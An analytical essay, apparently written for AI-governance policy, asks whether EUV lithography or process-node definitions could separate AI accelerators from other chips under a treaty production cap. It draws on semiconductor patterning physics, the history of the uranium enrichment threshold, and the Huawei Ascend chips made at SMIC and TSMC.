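# Whether EUV lithography and leading-edge process nodes separate AI accelerators from other chips

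## AI accelerators, process nodes and what a production limit must separate

An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip built mainly for the matrix arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Examples include Nvidia's H100, Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend series. AI developers use them by the thousand. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites estimates that OpenAI used 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips to train GPT-3 in 2020 and 25,000 A100s for GPT-4 in 2023. It also cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI that attributes about 40% of the growth in training computation to more chips and about 27% to better ones.

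Since quantity matters this much, a treaty could try to restrain AI development by capping how many accelerators the world's factories produce. It would need a rule for deciding which chips count toward the cap. That rule could be based on the process node, a named generation of chip manufacturing such as "7 nm", or on the manufacturing equipment, above all extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print very fine patterns with light of 13.5 nm wavelength.

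### From wafer to accelerator

Most companies that design accelerators do not manufacture them. Nvidia, for example, pays a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry supplies a design kit for one of its processes, and the designer lays out the circuit to suit that process. For a cutting-edge AI chip this takes a year or longer, according to IAPS, so the choice of node comes early and is expensive to change.

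Manufacturing starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. The factory, or fab, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical and shines ultraviolet light through a photomask, a kind of stencil that holds the circuit pattern. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, and etching then removes the material under the gaps. The fab repeats this cycle with different masks and materials, first to form the transistors and then the metal wiring above them. All the circuits on the wafer go through the whole sequence of hundreds of steps together.

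A saw then divides the wafer into dies, the rectangles of patterned silicon. Some dies have defects, and the share that work, called the yield, largely determines what each good die costs. The last stage is packaging, which protects the die and, in an accelerator, also places it beside memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes the H100, mounts the processor die beside six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), of which most versions of the product use five.

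A rule based on process node would also have to specify which die counts, because one package can hold several small dies made on different processes. Designers can reserve the expensive process for the parts that gain most from it. AMD's 2019 server processor, code-named Rome, combined 7 nm processor dies from TSMC with a 14 nm input-output die from GlobalFoundries.

Few companies make leading-edge chips, mainly TSMC, Samsung and Intel. SMIC is the most advanced foundry in mainland China. GlobalFoundries gave up its 7 nm process in August 2018, citing cost. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of EUV production machines. ASML and Nikon both sell the preceding generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which expose the wafer to 193 nm light through a film of water.

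### What a node name means

Decades ago, a node's name roughly matched a length on the chip, but since at least 1997 it has not matched any particular dimension. For the "7 nm" node, the industry's roadmap lists a transistor gate 20 nm long and a distance of 54 nm from one gate to the next, but no dimension of 7 nm.

Companies can also change process names at will. Intel's "10 nm Enhanced SuperFin" process packed transistors about as densely as TSMC's 7 nm process, N7. In July 2021 Intel renamed it "Intel 7", and renamed its own 7 nm process "Intel 4". The new names would have changed which chips a treaty cap "at 7 nm and below" covered, even though the manufacturing had not changed.

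Transistor density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre, is a better guide than the node label. Here, "7 nm-class" therefore means any process with roughly the density of N7, whatever its maker calls it. Laboratories that take chips apart can estimate density by measuring the spacing of features under an electron microscope, so the idea of a node still has some physical meaning even though the label no longer does.

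### Coverage, selectivity and stability

The rule must let a fab manager know, before starting a batch of wafers, whether the output will count against the cap. It must also let an outsider, such as an inspector or a rival government, reach the same answer from evidence the fab can show.

Defining AI accelerators by their purpose does not clearly separate them from other chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, define AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations". They add that the term may include other hardware that users can repurpose, and leave the precise definition to an annex. In their commentary, they acknowledge that no bright line separates AI chips from the rest. For example, many graphics processing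 units (GPUs) are used mainly to draw images and some mainly for AI, but the underlying arithmetic is similar. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the total computing capacity of a cluster in H100 equivalents and requiring monitoring above a threshold. This is a sensible way to regulate chips in use, but a production cap has to classify chips while they are still wafers in a fab, before there is a cluster to measure.

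Any proposed line can be put to three tests.

- **Coverage:** the line catches the accelerators that matter. A cap on GPUs alone would fail, because Google's TPUs are a different class of chip that does the same work.
- **Selectivity:** the line spares other chips. A cap on everything cut from 300 mm wafers would catch the leading accelerators, and with them phone processors, memory and a large part of the world's ordinary electronics.
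- **Stability:** the line stays put as technology changes. A list of capped products drawn up around the V100 in 2020 would have missed the H100, Nvidia's most advanced chip in 2024.

A rule can easily pass one test, but broadening it to cover more AI accelerators usually makes it less selective, so it also catches more other chips. A rule precise enough to do well on both coverage and selectivity today tends to become outdated quickly.

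### The uranium comparison

Arms control has a well-known line, 20% enrichment for uranium, that does fairly well on all three. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. The IAEA (2022), the UN-linked agency that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, defines high-enriched uranium in its *Safeguards Glossary* as uranium with 20% or more uranium-235 by weight. It classes this as "direct use" material, which a state could make into an explosive device without enriching it further. Uranium below 20% is "indirect use" material.

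Plant operators and inspectors can both measure uranium enrichment. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how inspectors weigh containers, use radiation detectors and send samples to laboratories. They concentrate on the material because obtaining it is the hardest step in building a bomb, and because uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track. Baker treats nuclear verification as a model for agreements on AI chips. If chips had a property like enrichment, a production cap could be based on it.

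The 20% line catches the material that weapon designers want, with a wide margin. The physicist John Holdren writes in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that they prefer uranium enriched above 90%, with 93% often cited as ideal. He explains that an explosive is possible in theory at 20% but hardly practical, because it would take so much uranium. The line also excludes nearly the whole civilian power industry, since most power reactors run on fuel enriched to only 3 to 5%, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. Some civilian uses are above the line, including research reactors that use 90% uranium to make medical isotopes.

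A limit on uranium enrichment is stable because it rests on physics. Centrifuges replaced an older method, gaseous diffusion, and cut the electricity needed for a given amount of separation roughly fiftyfold, from about 2,500 kilowatt-hours to about 50. This made crossing the limit much cheaper but did not change the explosive properties of uranium at a given enrichment.

### Why 20% is partly a convention

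Uranium's properties do not change abruptly at 20% enrichment. Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, trace the 20% limit to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who had to decide what fuel the United States could safely export for research reactors. He put the minimum enrichment for a nuclear explosion at about 5%, given an unlimited mass of uranium, and judged 10% "safe in any quantity". He thought a bomb made from 20% material would "require the utmost ingenuity". He still recommended allowing exports up to 20%, apparently because lower enrichment would have made the reactors worse and more expensive.

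Hafstad paired the higher figure with a limit on quantity. Between 10% and 20% enrichment, no country was to hold more than 2/C^1.7 kilograms of uranium, where C is the fraction of uranium-235. This was his estimate of the minimum for a one-kiloton bomb, about 100 kg at 10% enrichment and 31 kg at 20%. The quantity limit soon lapsed. In 1958 the United States abandoned the enrichment limit as well and began exporting weapon-grade fuel, almost 18 tons by 1978. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability of High-Assay Low* (2025), a note from a group of independent experts on fissile materials, recounts that the 20% limit returned for new reactor exports after India's nuclear test of 1974. The quantity limit was not restored with it.

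The work needed to enrich uranium gives no natural reason to choose 20% either. Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU), which depend on the uranium-235 concentrations going in and coming out, not on the type of machine. Holdren calculates that producing one kilogram of 93% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes 202 SWU if the waste retains 0.3% uranium-235. The table shows how much of that work is complete at each stage. The 20% row uses the same standard formula and waste assumption, and the other rows use Holdren's figures.

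| Starting material | Kilograms needed for 1 kg at 93% | SWU still to do | Share of work already done |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural, 0.7% | 232 | 202 | 0% |
| 5% | 19.7 | 58 | 71% |
| 20% | 4.7 | about 20 | 90% |
| 60% | 1.55 | 5.3 | 97% |

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's infographic *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) illustrates why most of the work of enrichment comes early, when most of the unwanted uranium-238 is removed. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. Reaching 5% enrichment means removing 860 atoms of uranium-238, reaching 20% means removing another 105, and going from there to about 90% means removing only 27 more. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021) uses the same 90% figure to explain that the 20% line matters because a country that has reached it could be ready to build a weapon in a relatively short time.

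The same arithmetic is also an argument against the 20% enrichment limit. To stop a weapons programme before it had done most of the separation work, the limit would have to be below 5%, within the range used for ordinary reactor fuel. A 20% limit avoids restricting that fuel but gives less warning of a weapons programme.

Specialists still disagree about the enrichment limit. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024, *Science*) estimated that uranium enriched above about 12% could make a practical weapon, and that several hundred to 1,000 kg of 19.75% material could match or exceed the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They proposed a limit of 10 to 12% for power-reactor fuel. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found this argument unconvincing. They said the limit should be set by weighing the risks of higher enrichment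 against its benefits, which they thought Kemp and colleagues had almost completely dismissed. Part of the disagreement is about what "practical" means. A thousand kilograms of uranium is impractical for a missile warhead but, as Kemp and colleagues point out, might be acceptable in a delivery van or a boat.

Most designers of the new reactors favour 19.75% enrichment because more uranium-235 almost always makes a design easier, and governments discourage anything at 20% or above. The threshold has therefore led designers to choose enrichments just below it, in a range that Hafstad would have allowed only in small quantities.

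IAEA safeguards apply to uranium on both sides of the 20% enrichment line, and the line helps determine how urgently inspectors need to notice a loss. The IAEA estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to turn high-enriched uranium metal into finished weapon components, one to three weeks starting from compounds such as the oxide, and 3 to 12 months starting from uranium below 20%. The amount that inspectors treat as significant also rises from 25 kg of contained uranium-235 above the line to 75 kg below it. A cap on accelerators that left other chip production unrestricted would depend much more heavily on its line, because an accelerator on the wrong side would escape the limit altogether.

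### The two candidate lines

A production limit based on process node would cap output of chips made at or beyond a stated generation, such as 7 nm-class or denser. The fab would know from its process records which chips the limit covers. An outsider could check those records, or measure feature spacing and transistor density on a sample die.

An equipment-based limit would cap production of chips made with a specified class of machine, usually EUV lithography machines. It would permit production that relies on DUV immersion machines instead, including multipatterning, in which the fab builds one fine layer from several exposures or from deposited spacers. To apply the limit, an inspector would need to know which machines a fab has and which wafers pass through them.

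## How chips are patterned with and without EUV

An EUV-based limit would be easiest to defend if nobody could make dense chips without EUV. Whether they can depends on how fine a pattern each type of machine can print in one exposure, and how fine a pattern a fab can make by combining several exposures.

### What one exposure can print

Engineers describe fine patterns by their pitch, the distance from one line to the same point on the next. The half-pitch is the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide. A formula called the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest half-pitch that one exposure can print:

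half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The wavelength is that of the machine's light, and the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of that light the optics can collect. The finer the lines on a photomask, the more they scatter light sideways, and optics that miss the scattered light cannot reproduce the pattern. The numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 in air. The water in an immersion machine raises this limit, and ASML's *Lenses & mirrors* gives 1.35 for the company's best DUV machines.

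The factor k1 covers everything else about the process, such as the light-sensitive coating and the angles from which light strikes the mask. Fabs try to lower it, but ASML puts the physical limit at 0.25. Below that value, the optics capture too little scattered light to form an image of evenly spaced lines.

The table shows the formula's results for DUV immersion and two generations of EUV machine, first with a realistic k1 and then with k1 at its physical limit.

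| Machine | Numerical aperture | Realistic k1 | Half-pitch | Pitch | Pitch at k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DUV immersion, 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.28 | 40 nm | 80 nm | 71 nm |
| EUV, 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 0.35 | 14 nm | 29 nm | 20 nm |
| Newest EUV, 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 0.35 | 9 nm | 17 nm | 12 nm |

EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than the light in an immersion machine. The standard EUV machine prints a pitch only about 2.8 times finer because its numerical aperture is a quarter of the immersion machine's and its k1 is higher.

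Fabs print pitches slightly below 80 nm with immersion lithography. ASML's *Light & lasers* gives 38 nm as the smallest feature printed with 193 nm light, which corresponds to a pitch of 76 nm and a k1 of 0.27. The limit is a pitch of 71 nm, so little room for improvement remains.

Fabs passed that limit long before 7 nm. The finest wires in TSMC's 16 nm process already had a pitch of 64 nm, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm*. No immersion machine can print that in one exposure, so TSMC built the finest layers in more than one step, without EUV.

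### How an EUV machine works

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of tin, which turn into a plasma that radiates at 13.5 nm. Almost everything absorbs this light, including air and glass, so the beam travels through a near-vacuum and bounces off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. The photomask is also a mirror. Each reflection loses about 30% of the light, so about 2% is left after eleven reflections, counting the mask (0.7^11 ≈ 0.02).

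The machines are therefore slow and use a lot of power. In a 2020 comparison, an EUV machine drew 1.31 megawatts and exposed 136 wafers an hour, while an immersion machine drew 0.13 megawatts and exposed 296.

Each EUV photon also carries about 14 times as much energy as a photon of 193 nm light, so a given dose contains far fewer photons. They arrive at random, and a shortage in one spot can break a line or join it to its neighbour. A higher dose reduces these defects but slows the machine further. This is one reason fabs cannot push k1 as low with EUV as with immersion.

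### Dividing a layer between two masks

The most direct way to get past the single-exposure limit is to split the lines between two masks. The fab prints and etches every second line, then coats the wafer again and prints and etches the rest in the gaps. Engineers call this litho-etch-litho-etch. Two patterns with an 80 nm pitch, one shifted by 40 nm, combine into one with a 40 nm pitch.

The lines from the second exposure have to land exactly between those from the first, and any misalignment is called overlay error. If the second set lands 3 nm to one side, neighbouring lines are alternately 43 and 37 nm apart. Some wires then sit too close together, which slows signals and can cause short circuits. A third or fourth mask adds more chances for error.

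### Self-aligned double and quadruple patterning

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids that problem by printing the lines only once. The extra lines form along the edges of the printed ones, so their position does not depend on a second exposure. To go from an 80 nm pitch to 40 nm:

1. The fab prints lines at an 80 nm pitch and etches them into a sacrificial layer. This leaves ridges called mandrels, which it trims to a width of 20 nm.
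2. It deposits a film 20 nm thick over the tops and sides of the mandrels and the floor between them.
3. It etches straight down until the film has gone from the horizontal surfaces. Upright strips called spacers remain on both sides of every mandrel.
4. It removes the mandrels with a chemical that leaves the spacers standing. There are now two spacers for each printed line, at a pitch of 40 nm.
5. It uses the spacers as a stencil to etch the layer below.

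Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats this process. The layer below is a second sacrificial layer, so step 5 produces new mandrels at a 40 nm pitch. The fab coats these with another film, etches it back and removes the mandrels, which leaves spacers at a 20 nm pitch. The films have to be thinner than in SADP, about 10 nm in this example.

Intel used SAQP for the fins in its 10 nm process. Fins are the thin upright ridges of silicon that form the body of each transistor. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* gives the successive pitches as 136, 68 and 34 nm. The second halving added only four steps to SADP (three etches and one deposition) and no extra lithography.

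The difficulty is controlling dimensions of a few nanometres. In the 80 nm example, a mandrel 2 nm too wide pushes its two spacers apart, so the distances between lines alternate between 42 and 38 nm, an error called pitch walk. *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes a complete sequence that starts from a printed pitch of 90 nm. The researchers deposited silicon dioxide spacers one atomic layer at a time, removed the first mandrels with an oxygen plasma and the second with a chlorine plasma, and made fins 7 nm wide at the top. Pitch walk averaged only 0.5 nm. Roughness was harder to control, and the edges of the lines still wavered by about 2.2 nm after the second round of spacers, a large amount for a 7 nm fin.

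### Cut masks and the cost of avoiding EUV

Spacers produce long, unbroken parallel lines, but a circuit needs lines that start and stop in particular places. The fab adds at least one more exposure, using a cut mask, or block mask. Siemens (2016), which sells chip-design software, explains that this mask trims the line tips and removes any lines the circuit does not need.

Cuts have to line up with the lines they divide, so overlay error matters again. At a 40 nm pitch, with lines and gaps each 20 nm wide, a cut centred on one line can extend halfway into the gap on either side. Its edges can then shift by about 10 nm before the cut misses part of its own line or damages the next. At a 20 nm pitch that margin is 5 nm, and it has to cover errors in the cut's size and shape as well as its position.

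A single immersion exposure also cannot print two cuts very close together, so the fab must spread them over several masks. James, an analyst at the chip teardown company TechInsights, found that Intel used three cut masks for the fins and four for the lowest wiring layer in later versions of its 10 nm process. Much of the expense of SAQP comes from these masks, since the quadrupling itself needs only one exposure.

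Holes are an even bigger problem. Chips need them for vias, the vertical connections between wiring layers, and a fab cannot simply use spacers to double a scattered set of holes. Suppose holes on one mask must be at least 80 nm apart. A circuit with a hole at every crossing of a 40 nm grid would need four masks, (80/40)², and one with a 28 nm grid would need about eight. Real circuits have far fewer holes, and designers can space them to reduce the number of masks needed, but that number still tends to rise quickly as the grid shrinks.

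Spacer patterning also restricts designers, because it favours straight lines that run in one direction with regular widths and gaps. Abercrombie, an engineer at the design-software company Mentor Graphics, says the masks are quite different from those for ordinary patterning, because each shape on the first mask becomes two on the wafer. Layouts must follow rules that keep every pattern printable, and these rules can waste space.

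Each extra exposure also adds a round of coating, developing, etching, cleaning and measuring, so wafers spend longer in the fab and have more chances to pick up defects.

EUV reduces these costs by printing the lines and their ends in one exposure, but it is an expensive way to print plain parallel lines. Rough published estimates put the relative wafer cost of a single immersion exposure at 1, SADP at 2, SAQP at 3 and a single EUV exposure at 4. EUV pays off when its one exposure also replaces the cut masks or several masks used to print holes. EEJournal reported Intel's Ben Sell as saying that on Intel 4, the company's first EUV process, one layer that would have needed five DUV masks and five exposures needed one EUV mask and one exposure.

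Using fewer masks also reduces alignment errors. According to WikiChip Fuse, Britt Turkot of Intel reported at a 2017 conference that EUV reduced errors in the position of via edges by 33 to 90%, depending on the shape. She attributed part of the improvement to merging several masks into one.

### How TSMC introduced EUV

TSMC began mass production of N7, its first 7 nm process, in April 2018 using only DUV immersion lithography. WikiChip Fuse lists the pitch and patterning method for each layer.

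| N7 layer | Pitch | Patterning |
|---|---:|---|
| Fins | 30 nm | SAQP |
| Gates | 57 nm | SADP |
| Wiring layers M0 to M4 | 40 nm | SADP |
| Wiring layers M5 to M9 | 76 nm | Single exposure |
| Wiring layer M10 | 124 nm | Single exposure |
| Wiring layers M11 and M12 | 720 nm | Single exposure |

Other sources put the fin pitch nearer 33 nm, which would still need SAQP. The rest of the table closely follows the limits of the optics. TSMC set five wiring layers at 76 nm, about the finest pitch that one immersion exposure can print, and five more at 40 nm, about the finest that SADP can reach. It could have made the lower wires finer, but stopped at 40 nm to avoid going beyond double patterning. The process still packed about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre in its densest form.

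EUV came in gradually after that. The table gives TSMC's later processes, with the number of EUV layers and the change in logic density.

| Process | Layers printed with EUV | Logic density |
|---|---|---|
| N7+ | Up to 4 | About 20% above N7 |
| N6 | Up to 5 | About 18% above N7 |
| N5 | More than 10, up to 14 | About 84% above N7 |
| N3 | More than 20 | Up to 70% above N5 |

The counts for N7+, N5 and N3 come from Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology*, and the count for N6 comes from the hardware news site AnandTech. All four processes use DUV machines for most of their layers.

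According to TSMC (2019), N7+ was the first commercial process to use EUV and entered volume production in the second quarter of 2019. AnandTech describes the four EUV layers in N7+ as non-critical and says TSMC used them mostly to speed up production and learn how to run EUV machines. Huawei was the most prominent N7+ customer.

N6 is the most awkward case for a treaty limit based on EUV. TSMC designed it so that customers could have existing N7 designs made with EUV on some layers. According to TSMC, the die size stays the same, but yield improves because the process needs fewer masks. A fab could therefore make essentially the same chip with or without EUV, and a limit on EUV production would count the N6 version but not the N7 version.

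An inspector cannot easily tell from a finished chip which machines printed it. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut through a phone processor that TSMC made on N6 and examined it under an electron microscope. They could distinguish double from quadruple patterning by the regular variation in line widths, but they did not try to identify which layers used EUV, because the cross-sections did not reveal the wavelength of light used. A limit based on equipment would need evidence from inside the fab, such as machine logs.

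### Where TSMC came to rely on EUV

EUV became central to TSMC's process with N5, which entered volume production in 2020. According to TSMC's conference paper, N5 used more than ten EUV layers, each replacing at least four immersion layers. SemiWiki, an industry site whose writer attended the talk, reports that the speaker put the number replaced at three or more. Draper (2020), in *TSMC Unveils Details of 5nm CMOS Production Technology Platform*, describes a wiring layer for which one EUV mask replaced five immersion masks and produced sharper patterns with fewer defects.

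This is because immersion SADP can't print pitches below about 38 to 40 nm, and SemiWiki's writer had heard that N5's second wiring layer would have a pitch of 28 nm. Without EUV, TSMC would have had to switch that layer to SAQP or to three or more separate exposures, and then add cut masks. A standard EUV machine can print a 28 nm pitch in one exposure at a k1 of 0.34, close to the realistic value in the earlier table.

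As a result, the total number of masks fell, for the first time in TSMC's history according to James. SemiWiki estimates that N7 uses 78 masks and N5 uses 70. Cadence, another design-software company, estimates that N5 uses about 75 and would have needed over 100 without EUV. In 2018 Cadence reported from a TSMC presentation that N5 used 30% fewer masks than N7. A chart in TSMC's paper shows a fall of only about 10%, so the 30% figure fits better as a comparison with a hypothetical N5 made using immersion lithography without EUV.

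In the same 2018 presentation, TSMC described N5 as "not manufacturable by immersion". This is the clearest statement from a foundry that EUV had become necessary, but it applies to a particular process, with particular design rules, that TSMC intended to sell in large volumes at a profit. TSMC's engineers chose the pitches and layouts because they had EUV. A company without EUV would choose different ones and could still reach a similar density.

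### Intel's 10 nm process

Intel set out to make 7 nm-class chips with DUV alone, and its experience shows how hard that can be. In *10 nm technology leadership* (2017), Intel vice-president Mistry gave targets of a 34 nm fin pitch, a 54 nm gate pitch, a 36 nm minimum wiring pitch and 100.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about 10% denser than N7.

Intel's wires were finer than TSMC's, and at a 36 nm pitch they were too fine for SADP. Cadence reported that Intel used SAQP for the fins and the two lowest wiring layers, and SADP for the next four layers, at pitches down to 44 nm.

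Intel first planned to ship 10 nm processors in the second half of 2016, but in April 2018 it postponed mass production to 2019 because too few of the chips worked. *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (Shilov, 2018) reports that chief executive Brian Krzanich blamed heavy multipatterning. Some features needed four, five or six exposures, which lengthened production and reduced yield. According to DV Hardware, Krzanich also told analysts that the trouble was tied to 10 nm being Intel's last technology without EUV.

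His explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. In the same month, TSMC was mass-producing N7 without EUV at nearly the same density. Intel had chosen finer wires and was also introducing cobalt wiring and a new way of placing contacts directly above the transistor gates. Any of these could have contributed to the delay. The comparison suggests that 7 nm-class production without EUV is manageable if designers keep most layers coarse enough for double patterning, but much riskier otherwise.

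Intel eventually made the process work and sold improved versions in volume, including one it renamed Intel 7. It adopted EUV only with the next process, Intel 4, and still used SAQP for that process's lowest wiring layer, at a pitch of 30 nm. James infers that Intel probably used EUV for that layer's cuts. Intel said that EUV reduced the number of masks by 20% but the number of process steps by only 5%. Mask counts can therefore exaggerate how much EUV simplifies the whole process, since most fab steps are not exposures.

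### What the physics forbids

Optical limits prevent a single immersion exposure from printing a pitch below about 71 nm, but spacers can make a finer pattern from that exposure. Two rounds of spacers turn a 76 nm pitch into 19 nm, which is finer than the 28 nm wiring pitch attributed to N5. DUV can therefore produce the dense lines for processes well beyond 7 nm. It is limited by the growing number of cuts and holes, the shrinking margin for error, and the time and money a fab is prepared to spend.

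DUV immersion lithography has no sharp cut-off at 7 nm, and specialists disagree about how far it can practically go. James, in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, calls immersion "perfectly capable of 7 nm processing" and thinks multipatterning could take SMIC to 5 nm and potentially 3 nm, at lower yield and higher cost. A writer for SemiWiki argues that a more compact arrangement of wires would allow a fairly easy move from 7 nm to 5 nm with DUV double patterning, but no further. TSMC's statement that immersion could not produce N5 seems to conflict with both, though much less so if TSMC meant that nobody would choose to manufacture N5 that way. SMIC has already slightly exceeded N6's density with DUV alone, according to Ahmad and Wagner, which shows that a company denied EUV will accept costs that TSMC would not.

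Standard EUV machines also have a single-exposure limit. Printing a 20 nm pitch with a numerical aperture of 0.33 would require a k1 of 0.244, which is below the physical minimum. Random defects cause problems even at wider pitches. Fabs then have to choose between the newer 0.55-aperture machines and the kind of multipatterning they used with DUV. As early as 2019, *Integrated self-aligned quadruple patterning flow for sub-7nm application*, by Liu, Thibaut and colleagues, compared the cost of immersion SAQP with that of EUV combined with SADP for pitches below 30 nm.

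Near a 20 nm pitch, one EUV scheme needs two masks each for the wires, cuts and vias, according to SemiWiki. The writer argues that such additions have made EUV no cheaper than DUV even at 3 nm. TSMC's purchases suggest that EUV is cheaper, because the company could buy as many immersion machines as it wanted and still went from four EUV layers in N7+ to more than twenty in N3. ASML's chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, attributed the increase to the advantages of replacing DUV multipatterning with single exposures. Wennink had an interest in selling EUV machines, but TSMC had no reason to buy them unless it expected them to save more than they cost.

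## Huawei's Ascend accelerators and the SMIC processes behind them

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, has sold Ascend data-centre accelerators since 2019, and for most of that time US sanctions have kept it from ordering chips from TSMC. SMIC, its main alternative, has no EUV machines. The Ascend line is therefore the closest thing to a test of an EUV-based limit, because it shows what skilled designers can do with equipment that such a limit would not restrict. The record needs careful reading because Huawei has changed foundries, and one product name can cover dies from two of them.

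### The first Ascend 910

Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in 2019, when TSMC could still supply the company. There is good evidence that TSMC made the main die on N7+, its first process with EUV layers. At the Hot Chips conference that August, Huawei described the chip as built on "7nm+ EUV" (Cutress, 2019, *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs*). TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* names the same process for a processor taken from one of Huawei's accelerator cards. According to Ahmad and Wagner, Huawei was the only customer N7+ ever had.

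A laboratory can recognise TSMC's N7+ process by its geometry. Ahmad and Wagner explain that N7+ fits three lines of one wiring layer into the space of two gates, a ratio that TSMC has used on only a few processes. But SMIC uses the same ratio without EUV, so the geometry can identify a known process but cannot alone prove which machines a fab used.

The 910 was competitive with Nvidia's A100. TechInsights describes 32 cores, each able to do 4,096 multiplications and as many additions of 16-bit numbers per clock cycle. At 1 GHz, that gives a peak of about 256 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS), within 20% of the A100's, at 310 watts. When 512 chips of each kind trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition model, the 910 cluster reached about 90% of the A100 cluster's score.

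### The 910B and the move to SMIC

In 2020 US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traced what Huawei did next through technical documents for the chips and for more than 20 server products. The second generation of the Ascend 910, the 910B, first appears in documents from October 2022. Anyone drawing up a list of capped products could easily confuse the two generations, because one first-generation model was already called the "Ascend 910 B", with a space.

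The table compares the two generations, using CSET's figures for the fastest models, TechInsights' figure for the 910's memory, and die sizes from the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*.

| | Ascend 910 | Ascend 910B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Foundry and process | TSMC N7+, with EUV | SMIC 7 nm-class, DUV only |
| Main die | 456 mm² | 666 mm² |
| Active cores | 30 to 32 | 20 to 25 |
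| Peak 16-bit arithmetic | 320 TFLOPS | 400 TFLOPS |
| Largest on-chip cache | 32 MB | 192 MB |
| High-bandwidth memory | 32 GB | 64 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s |

Huawei has thus made one accelerator family both with and without EUV, and the version made without it has the higher rated speed. The two versions have different designs, whereas a chip moved from N7 to N6 would keep the same design. Huawei spent at least two years redesigning the 910 for SMIC.

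CSET found that the improvement is smaller than it looks. For the 910, Huawei counted only the matrix units, which do most of an accelerator's arithmetic. For the 910B, it also counted the vector units, which handle simpler operations. With the vector units included, the 910 reaches 340 TFLOPS, so the real gain is 60 TFLOPS, or 18%. A faster clock accounts for two-thirds of that gain, and an extra vector unit in each core accounts for the rest.

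Huawei needed a die 46% larger to get that 18%. Tom's Hardware thinks the most likely reason is that SMIC's process packs transistors less densely. The additional 160 MB of cache would also take up about 60 mm², nearly a third of the extra area, at the cache density Ahmad and Wagner give for an earlier Huawei phone chip on SMIC's N+2 process. The die sizes are therefore a poor measure of what Huawei lost by going without EUV.

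To explain the missing cores, CSET suggested that Huawei either switched off defective cores because yields were low or chose a smaller die with fewer cores to get more chips from scarce wafers. The die photographs rule out the smaller die and appear to show only 25 cores in total. Defects may still explain why some 910B models have just 20 in use.

Sources also disagree about which SMIC process the 910B uses. Tom's Hardware says N+1, and CSET says N+2. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) says Huawei had run tens of thousands of wafers of its main AI die on N+2 and N+3. N+2 has the most support. The answer doesn't matter for a limit based on EUV, because SMIC runs all three processes without EUV.

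### TSMC dies in the 910B and 910C

In October 2024, a teardown revealed that SMIC was not Huawei's only supplier. TechInsights ground down the processor from a Huawei accelerator card, reportedly a 910B, and found TSMC's technology inside, according to heise online's *Surprise*. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) took this as a sign that China still could not reliably make enough advanced chips. Huawei had got around the sanctions through another company, Sophgo, which bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC, according to Epoch AI.

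The next model, the 910C, is essentially two 910Bs in one package, according to xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910*. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights took several 910Cs apart and concluded that TSMC had made the dies. The memory came from two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix.

Estimates of TSMC's share of Ascend dies have risen over time. In 2024 Patel and colleagues thought the smuggled supply was small compared with SMIC's output of the 910B. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* later reported that most 910C dies came from TSMC. Notebookcheck reports that Huawei obtained TSMC dies for nearly three million Ascend chips. If that figure counts single dies, it would be enough for about half as many 910Cs. The later estimates fit the teardowns better. A large part of China's supposedly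 home-made computing capacity in 2025 probably relied on dies made in Taiwan and memory from Korea.

That makes the 910C weaker evidence of what SMIC can do, but it may still be evidence of what DUV can do. The smuggled wafers were reportedly 7 nm, and TSMC makes 7 nm-class chips both without EUV (N7) and with it (N7+ and N6). N7 seems the best guess. Huawei had been the only N7+ customer, and heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* says SMIC's N+2 is reputedly a close copy of N7, which would have made it easier for Huawei to get similar dies from both foundries. If the guess is right, an EUV-based cap would have missed the 910C even though the world's leading foundry made its dies.

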